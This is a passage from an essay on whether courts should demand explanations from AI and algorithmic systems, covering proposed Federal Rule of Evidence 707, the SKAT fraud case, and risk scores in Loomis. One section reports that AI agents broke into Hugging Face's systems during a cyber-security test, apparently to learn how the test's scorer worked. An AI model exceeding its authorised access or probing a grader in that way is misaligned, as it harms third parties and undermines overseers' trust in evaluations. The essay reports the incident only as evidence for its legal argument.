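A likelihood ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample than if it is not. The odds of his guilt also depend on the other evidence, so they need not be a million to one.

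The defence wanted to read the program's source code, about 170,000 lines. The developer objected that the code was a trade secret and that validation studies had already shown the program to be reliable. The court ordered access, with confidentiality safeguards, so that the defence could prepare for the hearing on reliability. It noted that comparable programs already in use had turned out to have faults. A defence expert discovered that a program developed in New York was leaving some data out of its calculations, and found this only by reading the code.

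At the time, New Jersey applied an older test to such evidence, based on whether specialists generally accept the method. The dispute would be similar under Rule 702. *Pickett* was another case about secrecy, since people had written the code and others could understand it if given access. Reading a neural network's code would reveal much less, because the code only describes how to train and run the network. A defence expert would need the training data and, above all, the chance to run the system on inputs she chose.

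### The stalled rule on machine evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a judge can examine an expert's reliance on an AI system. But someone might instead offer the system's output directly, or through an employee who ran the system and knows nothing about it. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would close this gap by requiring machine-generated evidence to meet Rule 702's four conditions if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the drafters' example, a diagnostic report from an AI system that one side presents in a medical malpractice case.

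More than 70 people and organisations commented in writing on the proposed rule, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. The Justice Department argued that the existing rules were sufficient. It warned of "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", Law360 reports. Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that they can already do so. The National Law Review reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, thought "machine-generated" could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. It also reports a concern that the cost of technical experts would favour richer litigants.

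One participant in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected to borrowing the words of Rule 702, arguing that the committee should write standards for machines instead of making judges adapt standards written for human experts to models and algorithms. The objection has some force. A human expert can be asked whether she applied her method properly in this case, but in a neural network the method and its application are the same calculation. It is therefore unclear what the fourth condition adds to the third, except a check that the case resembles those on which people tested the system.

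The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the new version, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low rate of error. The draft also comes with guidance on what judges should consider:

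- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- whether its records allow others to reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it and have access to it
- whether the other side knows enough about how and why it works

Only the last of these directly calls for an explanation, but the guidance on opaque models is stricter than the list. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been established. The party offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes.

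Under this draft, good validation could make up for a missing explanation, but a rule that predicts wrongly half the time would fail even if it were readable and an expert explained it clearly. The expert has to show why people can rely on the process, which mostly concerns DARPA's second requirement, the system's strengths and weaknesses. She may not have to give the reason for a particular output, which is what Loomis and the loan applicant wanted.

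National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that courts may exclude a tool's results, however accurate, if its vendor refuses to disclose its error rates, training data and validation studies. This seems right to the extent that nobody else can test the tool, because the court then has only the vendor's word for the error rate.

The redraft did not go forward. The committee decided on 7 May to consult technical specialists first, and the body above it agreed in June to leave the rule for further study. The specialists met the committee in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, a distinction needed to tell when the rule applied. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward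 mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules by early November. Rule 707 therefore has no legal force, and judges have to rely on the existing rules.

An Ontario committee has sent the province's attorney general proposed rules for AI-generated evidence in civil cases (Legal 500, *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon*, 2026). Anyone offering such evidence would have to disclose the system, its training methods and the prompts. Judges would still decide whether the evidence is reliable. Disclosing a prompt takes almost no effort and is useful because the other side can then change the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

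### A fraud claim over automated payments

Courts do not always need to know anyone's reasons to decide who is liable. Under strict liability, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product however careful it was, so a court has to establish the defect but not what anyone was thinking. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point to this as one way for the law to deal with systems that nobody can explain. Fraud is different, because the victim has to show that a false statement influenced its actions, which means showing what influenced the computer if a computer made the payment.

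Between August 2012 and July 2015, Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, paid 4,170 claims for refunds of dividend tax, worth about £1.4 billion in total. Traders had bought and sold shares around the date of a dividend, which made it unclear who owned them at that moment and allowed more than one party to reclaim tax that had been paid only once. SKAT sued in England, arguing that the claims contained false statements and had deceived it, but lost in 2025, as Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) reports.

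SKAT's process was largely automatic. If a claim arrived in the correct form, SKAT paid it without meaningfully checking whether it was true. An employee handled the claims, but the job did not involve considering their contents, so no person had relied on the statements in them. English law also recognises "systemic reliance", where a computer system relies on information that no human reads. To establish this, SKAT needed evidence that the system's designers had built it on the basis that whoever submitted a form was telling the truth, but it produced none. The court found that the payments resulted from controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", and that SKAT's system could be exploited without being deceived.

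SKAT's system was easy to understand, since it paid whenever the form was complete. The case shows that a court assigning fault needs to know whether a false statement changed the system's decision, and that the system's owner may be the one who needs this explanation. Suppose an applicant lies to the bank about her income and then defaults. The bank can rerun its model with her true income. If the model would have refused her, the bank has good evidence that the lie made the difference. If the model does not use income, the lie did not affect the decision. The bank can run this test even on an opaque model, because it needs only the two outputs.

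The test would not fully settle whether there was systemic reliance, which also depends on what the designers intended. The designers of a neural network may have intended only that it predict defaults well, without deciding that it should rely on income. A bank would be in a better position if it had recorded, before any dispute, which statements it expected to matter and what it had done to verify them.

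Dechert concludes that an inadequate automated system "will be fatal" to a claim for fraudulent misrepresentation. One judgment can't support so broad a conclusion, and this one may be overturned. SKAT has permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal will hear the case in March 2027. Dechert also cites a 2025 discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. The paper warned that it can be exceedingly difficult to find out why an opaque system produced a particular output, and therefore to decide who caused a loss.

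### Looking for a motive in written reasoning

When agents write out their reasoning, investigators can search it for something like a motive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their cyber-security skills. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

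The evidence supports only the word "seemed", because a chain of thought often leaves out what influenced a model. A court would probably also use the finding differently from a defendant's motive. The law does not hold an AI agent responsible for anything, so the agents' reasoning would matter mainly as evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented. A record of what the agents did on earlier tests might be more useful for showing that than a correct account of why they acted as they did this time.

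### Whether validation is enough

Perhaps courts should stop asking for explanations and ask only for good tests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that properly tested accuracy should count for more than explainability in medical AI, as it does with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on these drugs because trials and experience show that they help.

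Explanations can also mislead. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which they knew to be a sign of danger. The reasoning seemed sound, but in a large trial in the late 1980s, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. A court could go wrong in the same way if it admitted evidence because the explanation behind it made sense.

For evidence about facts, I think London's argument largely succeeds.

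Two DNA samples either match or don't, so people can test a program on thousands of samples where they know the answer. If the program is nearly always right, a jury should consider its results even if its inner workings are obscure. The defence still needs enough access to check that the tests were sound, which was the point of *Pickett*.

Decisions about people are harder to defend in this way. High average accuracy does not help a person for whom the system is wrong. Suppose thorough tests show that a risk score is right for 95 people in 100, but a clerk has entered twelve arrests for a man who has had two. The man's score is probably wrong, and he can show this only if he can see that it used his arrests. Accuracy also does not make a decision lawful. A lending model might predict defaults more accurately by using ethnicity, but that would not be a defence to a discrimination claim.

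Testing is also weaker in court than in medicine. A drug trial compares people who took the drug with similar people who did not. A court cannot easily learn whether someone it imprisoned would have offended if released, just as the bank cannot easily learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Even where testing is possible, people have not always done it. Wisconsin's judges were using COMPAS before anyone had validated it on the state's population. The court in *Loomis* was too lenient by the standard London takes from medicine, because it accepted a system with neither an explanation nor local validation.

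### Whether human judges do any better

Another objection is that courts demand accurate explanations of machines' decisions when they do not get them for people's. In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, admitted in an essay that he often reached a decision by a hunch and looked for the legal justification afterwards. Phillips and colleagues reviewed psychological research that found people's explanations of their own judgements largely unreliable, which suggests that many other judges do the same but rarely admit it.

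In *Loomis*, the sentencing judge named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. When Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said that he had used the score only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The supreme court relied on his explanation that other factors supported the decision. He may well have been right about what he would have done, but nobody could repeat his decision without the score to check.

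A judge's reasons are useful even if they do not describe how she reached her decision. An appeal court checks whether the reasons she gave are sound in law and fit the evidence, without asking what she was thinking, and it can overturn the decision if they do not. Publishing her reasons also commits her to applying them consistently. If she rules that a missed payment justifies a refusal, a party in a later case can hold her to that reasoning or make her explain why the new case is different.

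An appeal court could assess a language model's written reasons in the same way, and if the argument was sound, its origin might not matter. But giving those reasons does not commit the model to following them in later cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres when asked about a river and a salt flat, but not when the question was reversed. Unless someone tests a model on many similar cases, the reasons it gives in one are no guide to what it will do in the next. Its mistakes may also affect more cases than a judge's, because one model can decide thousands of cases that would otherwise be divided among judges who make different errors.

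The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, issued advisory guidelines in October 2024 under which any AI tool a court uses must be able to provide understandable explanations for its output. According to Mondaq's summary, the guidelines treat this requirement as similar to a judge's duty to give reasons. They also forbid judges to delegate decisions to a computer program, however capable it is, so the explanation is meant to help a judge who must still write her own reasons.

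The guidelines, as summarised, require explanations that users and the people affected can understand, interpret and contest. They do not clearly require an explanation to be faithful to how the tool reached its conclusion. A tool might comply by writing a clear argument for a conclusion it had reached in some other way, as Hutcheson said he did. The danger is that a judge adopts the argument and signs reasons that neither she nor the tool used to reach the conclusion. In the experiments on reliance, people often accepted wrong advice more readily when it came with an explanation.

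Canada's directive on automated decisions, updated in June 2025, requires federal departments to give people a meaningful explanation of how and why they reached a decision. The directive is policy rather than law, but according to Mondaq, failing to follow it could count against a department when a court reviews whether its decision was reasonable.

It is also reasonable to ask more of a machine than of a judge, because a machine can provide more evidence of how it reached a result. The judge who sentenced Loomis cannot forget his risk score and sentence him again to show whether it mattered, but anyone with access to a model can remove a fact, run the model again and see whether the result changes. They can also repeat the test for a thousand other people. A court that wants to know whether a system relied on something improper would often learn more by ordering that test than by asking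 for a statement of reasons.
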